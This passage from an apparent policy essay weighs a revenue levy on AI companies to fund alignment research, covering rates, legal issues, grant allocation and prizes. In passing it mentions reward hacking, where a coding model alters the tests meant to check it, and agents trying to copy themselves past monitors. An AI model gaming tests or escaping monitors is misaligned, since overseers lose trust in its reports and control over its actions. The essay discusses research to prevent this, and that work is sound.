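| $135 billion, from the earlier run rates | $135M | $1.35B | $4.05B |
| $108 billion, from third-quarter revenue times four | $108M | $1.08B | $3.24B |
| $85 billion, estimated for calendar year 2026 | $85M | $850M | $2.55B |

Google, Meta and other developers would add to these sums, but their AI revenue is too mixed with their other revenue for a useful estimate.

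In the middle row, a 0.1% levy would add about 6% to the $1.75 billion that philanthropies expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A 1% levy would add about 60%, and a 3% levy would nearly triple the total, which might be more than the field could spend well.

As sales grow, a fixed rate raises more money whether or not the field needs it. The law could instead fix the budget and recalculate the rate each year:

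rate = research budget ÷ total revenue of the companies that pay

Raising a $1 billion budget would require a rate of 0.93% on revenue of $108 billion, or 0.31% if revenue tripled. A maximum rate would protect companies in a downturn. If the maximum were 2% and revenue fell to $40 billion, the levy would raise at most $800 million, and the research programme would need reserves to cover the other $200 million.

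Small companies need an exemption that doesn't create a sudden jump in what they owe as they grow. Sanders's bill applies to companies whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. If a 1% levy applied to all the revenue of any company above that threshold, a company with revenue of $199 million would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe $2.01 million. Exempting the first $200 million of every company's revenue removes the jump. The second company would then owe $10,000, and the levy would raise only $2 million less from each large company.

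### Who would end up paying

Companies could pass part of a levy on to their customers. In a simple competitive market, customers bear this share of a small levy:

*S* ÷ (*S* + *D*)

*S* is the percentage by which companies reduce what they supply when the price they receive falls by 1%. *D* is the percentage by which customers reduce what they buy when the price they pay rises by 1%. If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, customers bear three quarters of the levy, so a $100 purchase with a $1 levy would cost them about 75 cents more. The formula is only a rough guide for frontier AI, which has few sellers. If customers can easily switch to an untaxed model, *D* is high and the taxed company has to absorb more of the levy.

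OpenAI has recently been cutting prices aggressively to win customers. If it and Anthropic paid the same levy, both could raise prices without losing business to each other. That would be much harder for a company that paid the levy alone.

Taxpayers could also bear part of the cost. A profitable American company can normally deduct a business tax from its income before calculating its 21% federal income tax. If it paid a $100 million levy, its income tax would fall by $21 million, so the government would gain only $79 million. Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a tax on AI revenue that companies could not deduct, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026).

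#### Companies that lose money

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they don't make a profit. A revenue levy would reach them, but it would add to their losses. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion and Anthropic had one of $567 million (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). A 1% levy on that quarter's revenue would have cost OpenAI $100 million and increased its loss by just under 1%. It would have cost Anthropic $170 million and increased its loss by 30%, because Anthropic had more revenue and was close to breaking even.

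Neither company would have struggled to pay. Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and OpenAI was raising new funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A smaller developer might have trouble, even with an exemption. The law could let it pay later with interest or pay in shares, though the government would lose the money if the company failed first.

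#### Competition with China

Critics argue that token taxes would help foreign AI companies. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarises the objection that American businesses would send more of their work to foreign providers. The inventor Palmer Luckey called the idea a tax on American companies that would make foreign models more attractive.

Customers are unlikely to change suppliers over a 1% levy, though they might over one of 10% or more. According to the same newsletter, token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. At that pace, they fall by 1% in less than a day. Even if they fell only tenfold a year, a 1% levy would undo less than two days of price cuts. Banks and hospitals that worry about sending their data to China are especially unlikely to switch over such a small increase.

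A levy on sales to American customers would also give companies little reason to move their data centres, because the amount they owed wouldn't depend on where the computers were. Taxes on data centres give companies more reason to move them. Tax Foundation analysts warn that two Senate proposals to end tax breaks for data centres could drive investment overseas, according to Leddy.

A levy might slow American AI companies slightly by leaving them less to spend on stronger models. At its third-quarter revenue pace, Anthropic would owe $680 million a year under a 1% levy. It was spending about $18 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. People who think AI companies are moving too fast would count any slowdown as a benefit.

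#### Taxing a business input

Many economists prefer to tax profits, because a tax on something businesses use can discourage them from using it even when it makes them more productive. Casar replies that profits may have little to do with AI, while revenue from a tax on AI use grows with the problem he wants to solve. His argument also applies to funding alignment research, since AI systems do more damage when they fail if they are more widely used.

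Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warn that a tax specifically on AI would slow its adoption and might not raise enough to help with the national debt. The revenue concern hardly applies to an alignment levy, which needs to raise only about a billion dollars. The levy could still slow adoption, but a 1% charge should do so much less than a tax large enough to replace lost income tax.

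### Taxes, fees and earmarking

Under US law, a fee pays for a service or privilege that the government gives to the payer, and it should roughly match the service's cost or value. A tax raises money for public purposes and need not benefit the payer. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a harbour maintenance charge of 0.125% of the value of a ship's cargo was a tax, even though the government defended it as a fee for using harbours. The Court reasoned that the value of the cargo didn't reliably reflect how much a shipper used the harbour. The government therefore could not impose the charge on exports, which the Constitution protects from taxation.

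An alignment levy on revenue would probably also count as a tax, because a company with twice the revenue would pay twice as much without receiving twice as much useful research. A charge for government testing would look more like a fee. If officials spent $5 million examining a company's new model before release, they could charge that company $5 million.

The distinction affects who can create the charge. An agency can set fees for its services under existing law, but only Congress can authorise a tax. The Constitution also requires bills for raising revenue to begin in the House of Representatives. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court held that this rule generally doesn't cover a law that creates a particular programme and raises money to support it. A bill for an earmarked levy might therefore be able to start in the Senate, but starting it in the House would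 avoid a dispute over whether the rule applies.

Congress can let an agency adjust the rate. American telephone companies pay a percentage of certain revenue into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet connections, and the Federal Communications Commission recalculates the rate every quarter. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because Congress had given the agency enough guidance. A law could likewise fix an alignment budget and have an agency calculate the rate, provided it stated clearly what the money was for and how much the agency could collect.

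Earmarking levy money for alignment research does not guarantee that it will be spent on that research. Sanders's bill places the shares in a trust fund, but the annual distributions are only "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would have to pass a separate law to spend them. This is how the Nuclear Waste Fund accumulated billions of dollars that nobody could use. A permanent appropriation would release levy money automatically each year, but a later Congress could still repeal it or redirect the money with an ordinary law.

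A government could also offset the levy by cutting what it already spends on alignment research, even if it spends all the levy money as the law requires. Suppose it spends $150 million a year on this research, then introduces a levy that raises $1 billion for the same use. If it cancels the old programme, alignment research gains only $850 million. A rule against cutting existing spending would help, but a later Congress could repeal that too.

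### Credits for companies' own research

Companies will ask for credit against the levy for the alignment research they already do. They have a reasonable case, since some of the most useful research needs access to their unreleased models. But if the credit is too generous, the levy could fund little new research.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic owe $1.08 billion under a 1% levy and already spend $400 million a year on research that would qualify. The levy's effect depends on how the credit for that research works.

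| Credit rule | Cash the companies pay |
|---|---|
| No credit | $1.08B |
| Full credit for all approved research | $680M |
| 50% credit for all approved research | $880M |
| Full credit only for research above the earlier $400M | $1.08B, falling by $1 for each extra dollar they spend |

Under the second rule, the companies receive $400 million for work they were doing anyway. They could also expand their own research at no extra cost, because each dollar they spent would reduce the levy by a dollar, until they paid no cash and independent researchers received nothing. The last rule gives credit only for additional work, but this favors companies that had neglected alignment over those that had always paid for it. A company that starts from zero gets credit for its first dollar, while one that already spends $200 million gets none until it spends more.

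Capping the credit at half of each company's levy would guarantee at least $540 million for outside research. Someone independent would have to approve the projects that earn the credit, whatever the cap, because companies would have a reason to relabel ordinary product development as alignment research.

A tax credit would reward safety research without a levy. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates Americans for Responsible Innovation's 25% credit with an imaginary company, Matrix, which has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Matrix would receive a $10 million credit. If the credit reduces its tax bill by that amount, as tax credits normally do, Matrix pays $30 million for its research and taxpayers cover the other $10 million.

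Haykel also describes the $10 million as income on which Matrix would pay no tax, which is a much smaller benefit. At a tax rate of 21%, exempting $10 million would save Matrix $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent on research. A bill would have to specify which of the two benefits applies.

Matrix qualifies only if it spends more than it did the year before, but Haykel calculates the credit on all $40 million, not just the increase. If Matrix had spent $39 million the previous year, taxpayers would give it $10 million for adding $1 million of research. If it had spent $40 million, it would get nothing. Applying the 25% only to the increase would cost taxpayers $250,000 in the first case, but would give Matrix a much weaker reason to take part.

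OpenAI and Anthropic currently have no tax bill, so they would gain nothing from an ordinary tax credit. Haykel suggests the credit could be refundable, which means the government would pay a company in cash for any part of the credit that exceeds its tax bill. Congress might be reluctant to send cheques to companies that investors value at about $1 trillion or more. A credit against a revenue levy avoids this problem, because a company owes the levy even when it makes a loss.

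## Deciding who spends the money and on what

Legislators could leave the choice of which researchers to fund from a levy to a government agency, a research council, an independent non-profit or a body that includes representatives of the companies paying the levy.

### Who allocates the money

Suppose a group that tests AI models earns $8 million a year, $5 million of it from Anthropic. A damning report on Claude could cost the group more than half its income. Koivula and Tlaie compare this position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They propose that AI companies pay into a common pool, which an independent fund would use to choose and pay the testers. Their proposal doesn't cover alignment researchers. If Anthropic and three other companies each put in $5 million,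 Anthropic would supply a quarter of the money but could not withhold any tester's fee.

A tester paid from the pot may still own shares in a company or hope to work there. Koivula and Tlaie would therefore put a non-profit in charge, with advice from industry and civil society, and set minimum standards for testers' experience and security. Testers who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. Anyone who faced interference could report it through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

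Most of these rules would suit alignment research too, but rotation would not. A researcher studying how deception develops over several generations of one company's models would have to start again elsewhere. Contributions to the pot are also voluntary, so companies that disliked the findings could all stop paying, which a levy would prevent.

Philanthropic funding has its own conflicts of interest. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the Hugging Face hack, had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for their future donations. Money from Anthropic's founders could therefore pay for an investigation of Anthropic or its main rival. The supply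 of such money also depends on how investors value AI companies, as Stan points out, whereas a levy would tie it to sales.

| Who allocates | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can handle secret material and negotiate access to models | Struggles to keep specialists |
| Research council | Has experience of peer review and conflicts of interest | May lack reviewers who know the field |
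| Independent non-profit | Can hire and decide quickly | May close, as the Meridian Institute did while running the AI Safety Fund |
| Body with company seats | Knows the newest models | Can steer money away from awkward questions |

Speed is the best argument for a non-profit. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Resolution, the new alignment organisation, went from a first conversation to a confirmed $160 million in six weeks, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A private donor can accept the mistakes that come with this pace, but a public body that gave out $160 million on two people's judgement would have trouble defending itself when a grant failed.

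A single allocator's blind spots also affect the whole field. Commenting on a post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, a critic argued that most of the organisation's staff lack detailed models of the hardest parts of alignment, and so rarely fund research that people with such models think would help. The critic may be wrong, but if a levy gave all its money to one body with the same problem, researchers would have nowhere else to apply. Dividing the money between a research council and a non-profit would give them a second chance. Company engineers could advise both on whether an experiment was feasible, without voting on which projects to fund.

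### What counts as alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, the research fund to which OpenAI gave $7.5 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to two problems. The first is how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, for example by using a monitor that blocks an agent from copying itself to another computer. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions, for example by training an agent to have no inclination to copy itself.

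These tests exclude a faster chatbot, but a lot of work falls on the boundary. Formal software verification, for example, uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. Jake Mendel, who made a grant in this area for Coefficient Giving, describes in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) how Jason Gross's request for $10,000 of compute grew into a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. They later founded Theorem, a verification start-up that raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Mendel thinks verification could reduce reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing the task properly, such as when a coding model alters the tests that are supposed to check its program.

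Software buyers will also pay for programs without bugs. Suppose a frontier AI company spends $30 million a year on verification tools for its coding product. It could rename the team "alignment" and report $30 million of alignment research without running any new experiments. A stricter rule would count only spending beyond what the product needs. If the company spent another $4 million finding out whether models trained with the tools also stopped cheating on other tasks, only the $4 million would count. An auditor could check the division against budgets from before the levy, when the company had no reason to exaggerate its alignment spending.

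Safety research can also make AI more capable. The Alignment Project is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, of Stanford, to study a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The solutions it reaches follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards aligned ones; with today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says the pair will also test whether a related change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If the work cut the computation needed for training by 20%, a company could give its next model the equivalent of 25% more training for the same money.

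Rejecting every project with such a side effect would exclude much of the best work. OpenAI says that responsible development needs safety research that is "tightly integrated with model building and deployment", and a researcher who understands training well enough to make it safer will often see how to make it cheaper. Reviewers could instead ask whether the safety benefit would remain if companies spent all the savings on stronger models. For a project like the Stanford one, they could also ask to see results before publication. Resolution similarly plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether the findings could be misused.

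### How the Alignment Project works

The Alignment Project is the closest existing model for distributing levy money as grants. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13.

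Applicants first submitted a short proposal. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for proposals: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then spent about four weeks improving the proposal with a UK AISI researcher, called a research sponsor. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors had no seat on the final assessment panel because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write.

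Each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria. This is reasonable when a company is giving away its own money, but the rule would need to change under a levy because it would let Anthropic or OpenAI mark down research they didn't want.

Researchers could receive cash, cloud computing to run their own experiments, and credits for querying companies' models, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Neither the computing nor the credits are a substitute for access to an unreleased model. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. This protects public money, but a small non-profit that spends £40,000 a month has to find the first £40,000 elsewhere.

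The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million before UK AISI announced the winners in February 2026. At an average of £450,000 a project, the original amount would have paid for about 33 projects. The extra £12 million roughly doubled the number of awards without a new call for proposals, which suggests that there were more good applicants than the original fund could support.

A 1% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would raise $1.08 billion if revenue continued at its third-quarter pace, enough to pay for about 1,800 projects of average size. That is more than twice the number of applications UK AISI received.

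The programme has also proved fragile. The UK government promised a second round for summer 2026 when it announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI later said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and members of the team that ran the fund have left to start Resolution. It is unclear whether their departure ended the plans for a second round. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that government AI safety institutes have generally struggled to keep staff, and a levy fund inside a government agency would face the same difficulty.

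### How fast the field can absorb money

Judging alignment proposals takes people who understand the research, and there are few of them. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimates that between 30 and 60 people in the world do serious AI safety grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025. Mendel expected them to make more than $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million each. The year before, the team had made $40 million. (The $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for 2025 also covers security and fieldbuilding.)

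Mendel says that the team tripled its staff over the year, roughly tripled its grants and saw no fall in the average value of what it funded. If that is right, a shortage of staff to assess grants was holding back good projects. The evidence is weak, because the team was judging its own grants and most of the research had barely begun.

Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to award more than $30 million in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Spending $1.08 billion a year would take 36 grantmakers at $30 million each, or 23 at the 2025 rate of $47 million each. Either number is a large share of the world's AI safety grantmakers. Spending the revenue from a 0.1% levy would take only three or four.

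Higher pay alone won't close the gap. Coefficient Giving's 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, offered starting pay of up to about $287,000. Thirty-six people on that salary would cost about $10 million, or 1% of the levy. But the job suits people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. When Mendel received his own offer, he was the only candidate left.

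Some people doubt that the shortage is severe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, hires people for a month or two to investigate organisations and then directs millions of dollars on their advice. One of these temporary grantmakers, commenting on the same post, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving needed rare specialists to find them. A Coefficient Giving manager replied that some groups were in a queue, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard. New staff would also spend much of their time working out which organisations ought to exist and finding people to start them, which takes far longer than answering applications.

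Levy money could therefore go first to renewals and larger grants for groups that have already done good work, since these require the least judgement per dollar. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution was larger than the total Mendel expected his team to give in 2025. Training grantmakers would help in later years. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship in which junior grantmakers help lead investigations. Prizes could also reduce the need for grantmakers, although somebody still has to design and judge them.

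A levy would have to compete for these people with a large amount of new private money. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year and gave 5% of their spending to alignment, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, well above the proceeds of a 1% levy. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Those pledges were worth about $37.8 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion, and would be worth about $100 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. The pledges are not limited to alignment and reportedly are not legally binding.

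When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a large charitable fund, people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations, expecting it to support them, but the money disappeared within months. A levy fund could reduce the risk of a similar shortfall by spending less than it collects in its first years and committing the rest to multi-year grants.

### Testing whether the research is additional

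A company may respond to a levy by cutting its own safety research. For example, a company that spends $200 million a year on safety research might pay a $100 million levy and cut that spending by $60 million.

| | Before the levy | After the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own safety research | $200M | $140M |
| Outside research that the levy funds | $0 | $100M |
| Total | $200M | $240M |

If a levy raises $100 million for outside research and the company responds by cutting $60 million from its own safety research, the levy adds only $40 million. The real gain could be smaller, because company staff can work on unreleased models and outsiders usually can't. If a dollar of outside research is worth less than 60 cents of the company's, the $100 million doesn't make up for the cut. But if the company's safety team mostly did product work labelled as safety, the cut removes little safety research.

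A company can also cut safety spending without the cut showing in its accounts. Suppose it had planned to raise its safety budget from $200 million to $260 million, but kept it at $200 million because of the levy. Alignment research has lost the same $60 million. In a fast-growing industry, an auditor should therefore compare safety spending with the company's total research spending as well as with the previous year's figure.

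The law could discourage cuts by adding the amount a company cuts to the levy it owes, so that a company that cut $60 million would owe $160 million. This would remove the saving, but it would also penalise a company that had found a cheaper way to do the same research, and it would make relabelling more tempting. The rule would work only with a strict definition of what counts.

Grants to outsiders need a separate test of whether the research would happen without them, because some of the researchers would have found the money anyway. The Alignment Project makes applicants justify their budgets and declare money from other sources. UK AISI's *Grants* tells applicants to the smaller Challenge Fund to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". These precautions are sensible, but applicants have no reason to admit that their projects would go ahead without the grant.

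Following up the applicants who narrowly missed out would be more informative. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it didn't fund. If 15 of those teams did the research with other money, about 37% of the winners probably would have too. The true figure might be higher, since the winners had stronger proposals and could have attracted other donors more easily.

In the $100 million example, that would mean $37 million of the outside research would have happened without the levy. If the donors who would have paid for it fund other alignment projects instead, alignment research loses nothing, but if they move to another cause, the levy's net addition falls from $40 million to $3 million.

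### Paying for automated research

AI systems that do alignment research could shift spending from salaries to computing. Irving and his co-founders are planning for this at Resolution. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, they say they aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first, then at least ten times as much if the early work succeeds. If they raised $1 billion, spent it evenly over four years and paid 80 people $500,000 each a year, salaries would take $40 million of the $250 million annual budget. Most of the rest could pay for tokens, which AI systems would use to attempt proofs and run experiments.

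Buying AI tokens needs far fewer grantmakers per dollar, but it would send much of a levy back to the companies that paid it. If a fund used $400 million of a $1.08 billion levy to buy tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies would recover 37% of their payments as sales. The law could instead require them to sell the tokens at cost. If half the normal price was profit, the same $400 million would buy twice as many.

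Funding may not get researchers access to the best models. Irving and his co-founders expect companies to keep some of their newest models from wide release for long periods, and to share them only with outsiders who have strong security. They add that in some cases a company may not be free to decide alone who gets access. If a secure facility cost $10 million a year, an organisation of Resolution's size could afford it, but a team with a £450,000 grant could not. A levy fund could build one facility for many small teams, and the levy law could require companies to give approved researchers access to their models through it.

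Whether automated research will produce enough alignment progress is much less certain. The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 demonstration did well on a task that gave them a score to improve, but many alignment problems don't have one. Somebody has to decide which theorem is worth proving or which experiment would reveal a hidden goal, and Irving and his co-founders say today's models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They plan to check theory against experiments so that fewer false results survive. Even so, they are not confident that automation will work in time, because some mistakes will be very hard to catch.

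A levy fund doesn't have to decide in advance how to split its money between salaries and compute. Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $108 million outright and made another $52 million depend on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. A levy fund could structure its larger grants the same way, moving money from salaries to compute only as automated results held up when people checked them. It would also have to keep paying for junior researchers. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and if every funder made that choice, there would soon be too few people able to check the automated results.

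## Judging when a prize works better than a grant

Prizes could ease the shortage of grantmakers, but they suit only some kinds of research. Economists expect a prize to work better than a grant when nobody can easily predict who will succeed, anyone can check whether a team has succeeded, and entrants can pay for their own work until the prize is awarded.

### What the researchers know and the funder doesn't

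*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts. It concludes that any of them could be best, depending on how much the funder and the researchers each know about an invention's likely cost and value.

Suppose that 20 teams each have a different idea that costs $10 million to try, and exactly one idea will work, but nobody knows which. A foundation could fund all 20 with $200 million in grants. It could instead offer a $200 million prize, but that would save no money, because each team's 5% chance of winning would be worth $10 million on average, which just covers its cost.

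Now suppose that 15 of the teams privately know that their ideas won't work. They might still accept grants, but they wouldn't spend their own money on a contest they expected to lose. The other five teams would each have a 20% chance of winning, so a $50 million prize would attract them. The prize now costs a quarter as much as the grants, although the foundation still has to guess that $50 million is enough.

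Grants also give researchers some reason to deliver. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, point out that American science agencies pay in advance but consider past results when awarding the next grant, so a researcher who produces nothing may not get more money. This works less well for newcomers, who have no record to judge, and for anyone who doesn't plan to apply again.

Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes and so has an interest in them, reviews Wright's model in more detail. A contract is better for routine work that is likely to succeed. Prizes suit problems that are difficult but not wildly speculative, especially when few people can solve them or the funder doesn't know who can. Wright also warned that competing teams may duplicate work and keep their findings secret. Secrecy would be a serious problem in alignment research, where hearing about one team's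 failed experiment could save another team months.

### Whether the sponsor can recognise success

The Wolfskehl prize offered money for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians could check without considering whether it would sell. Most inventions are harder to judge. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, describes a $30 million prize that American electricity companies offered in 1992 for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical specification, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 refrigerators by 1997. Whirlpool sold too few and never got the prize. Without the sales test, the sponsors would have paid for a refrigerator that too few customers wanted.

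Strict rules can also deter entrants. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that was 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents and needed only two hours of training to use. Nobody claimed the money. Williams cites an argument that the competition had too many requirements, but a larger prize might also have produced a winner.

Loose rules cause a different problem, because entrants have to trust the sponsor to pay. The British government offered £20,000 in 1714 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for partial payment, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. Gallini and Scotchmer worry that the sponsor of a vaccine prize might similarly find an excuse not to pay, or might pay for a mediocre vaccine just before a better one arrives.

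Sponsors of basic research often can't describe the result in advance. A prize for a known goal gives nobody a reason to pursue an unexpected discovery, and Williams finds wide agreement that grants are better for this kind of work. Much alignment research is basic in this sense, because researchers are still working out which properties of a model to measure.

Even a good test doesn't measure every quality that matters. Challenge Works describes a model by Galasso, Mitchell and Virag in which contestants concentrate on what the rules measure and neglect qualities such as ease of use. Letting the winner keep the patent gives it a reason to improve those qualities too. This would suit alignment badly, because the public benefits most if every AI company can use a successful method. A sponsor could instead buy the patent and release the method, as the French government did with daguerreotype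 photography in 1839. Other people then made many improvements to the technique.

### When a team should enter

A team that cares only about expected gains should enter a contest if

*p* × *P* + *B* > *C*

where *p* is its chance of winning, *P* is the purse, *B* is the value of side benefits such as publicity, and *C* is the cost of competing.

Suppose a foundation offers $1 billion for an alignment result, there is a 20% chance that anyone wins, and 20 equally good teams compete. Each team has a 1% chance of winning, so its expected prize is $10 million. If the prize is paid in five years and the team discounts future money at 10% a year, that $10 million is worth about $6.2 million today ($10 million ÷ 1.1⁵). If competing brought no other benefits, a team that needed $8 million to compete would stay out.

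The 20 teams would spend at most $124 million in total. The foundation's expected payment is $200 million in five years, worth about $164 million today if its investments earn 4% a year. Each dollar of expected prize money therefore buys at most about 76 cents of research, compared with a dollar for a grant. The prize can still be better value if the teams choose better projects than a grantmaker would. But the foundation also has to keep the full $1 billion available in case somebody wins.

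A prize can attract too many teams. Suppose each team has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, a solution is worth $100 million to society, and the sponsor offers a prize of the same amount. If several teams succeed, the sponsor picks one winner at random.

| Team joining | Increase in the chance that anyone succeeds | Value of that increase to society | Team's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
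| 4th | 7.3 percentage points | $7.3M | $8.6M |
| 21st | 1.2 percentage points | $1.2M | $4.2M |

The 21st team would be willing to spend up to $4.2 million to compete, although its work would add only $1.2 million of expected value. Most of its expected winnings come from reducing other teams' chances. Parallel attempts are more useful when the teams try different approaches, and they may also produce a better or earlier solution.

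A team must also fund its work before it can win the prize. In the billion-dollar example, even a team that spent only $6 million would lose that money 99 times out of 100. A company can spread that risk over many projects, but a university laboratory usually can't. Williams cites the economist Paula Stephan's argument that academics may be able to compete only if grants or industry partners already support related work.

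Milestone awards help with this problem. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large contests, is offering $101 million for treatments that restore muscle, cognition and immune function in older people. In August 2026 it gave ten teams $1 million each to prepare for clinical trials (XPRIZE 2026), and it will award a grand prize of up to $81 million in 2030. The judges chose the ten teams partly for the strength of their scientific reasoning and their readiness for trials. Milestone awards therefore require much the same judgement as grants, so a sponsor that relied heavily on them would still need the experts it had hoped to do without.

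### How large prizes have turned out

The $10 million Ansari X Prize had a simple test. A private team had to fly a craft capable of carrying three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Burt Rutan's team won in 2004 with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The flights showed that private spaceflight was possible, but they didn't produce a service that customers could buy.

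DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, set a similarly clear task for driverless vehicles. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert course, and none got as far as eight miles. It doubled the prize and tried again the next year. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. Members of the competing teams went on to lead Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. The contest built on push funding from American military grants, which had supported research on driverless vehicles since the 1980s.

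A prize can go unclaimed when competing is expensive, as the Google Lunar XPRIZE did. It offered $30 million, including $20 million for the first private team to land on the Moon, travel 500 metres and send back pictures. XPRIZE extended the deadline several times, but the contest ended in 2018 without a winner. Teams had to pay for a rocket launch before they could find out whether their landers worked, and XPRIZE cited fundraising, technical and regulatory difficulties as reasons for the failure. SpaceIL, one of the finalists, reached the Moon in 2019 but crashed while trying to land.

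XPRIZE Carbon Removal had a $100 million purse, funded by Elon Musk's foundation, and attracted about 1,300 teams. It gave 15 teams $1 million each in 2022, three years before the final awards. The $50 million grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on small farms in India to absorb carbon dioxide.

A contest can also pay out only part of its purse. In September 2026, XPRIZE (2026) announced final awards of $4.55 million from its $11 million wildfire competition, or about 41% of the purse, not counting any earlier milestone awards. In one track, teams had to detect and put out a fire within ten minutes, anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres of difficult terrain, without disturbing decoy fires. XPRIZE awarded $3.5 million in this track, including a $1 million bonus for accurate detection, and the other $1.05 million for detecting fires from space.

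XPRIZE did not say why it kept the rest, but it was probably because nobody completed the full task. It praised "meaningful progress", and an executive at Lockheed Martin, one of the sponsors, said that "the final prize remains on the horizon". The awards for detection from space went to achievements such as system integration and commercial readiness, so the judges had to do more than check a finishing time.

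| Prize | Money offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari X Prize, 2004 | $10M | Paid in full |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004 | $1M | No vehicle finished |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2005 | $2M | Paid to Stanford |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE, 2018 | $30M | No winner, though some teams received smaller awards |
| XPRIZE Carbon Removal, 2025 | $100M | $50M grand prize paid, along with smaller awards |
| XPRIZE Wildfire, 2026 | $11M | $4.55M in final awards |

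If no one wins the prize, the sponsor spends little, but the teams have still spent time and money, and the sponsor may have waited years to learn that the task was too hard.

### Promising to buy a result

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a product that meets a set specification, or to subsidise its purchase. Its main purpose is to protect a supplier from being underpaid after investing. Suppose a company builds a $200 million factory that can make vaccine doses for $2 each. Once the factory exists, governments can offer $2.10 a dose, and the company will do better to accept than to sell nothing. If it foresees this, it won't build the factory.

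Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, whose victims mostly live in poor countries. Donors tried the idea with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who had all helped to design the programme, report the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

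In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that agreed to supply vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each company's share depended on how much of the projected need of 200 million doses a year it promised to meet. GSK and Pfizer first committed to 30 million doses a year each, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million, paid as a subsidy on its early sales.

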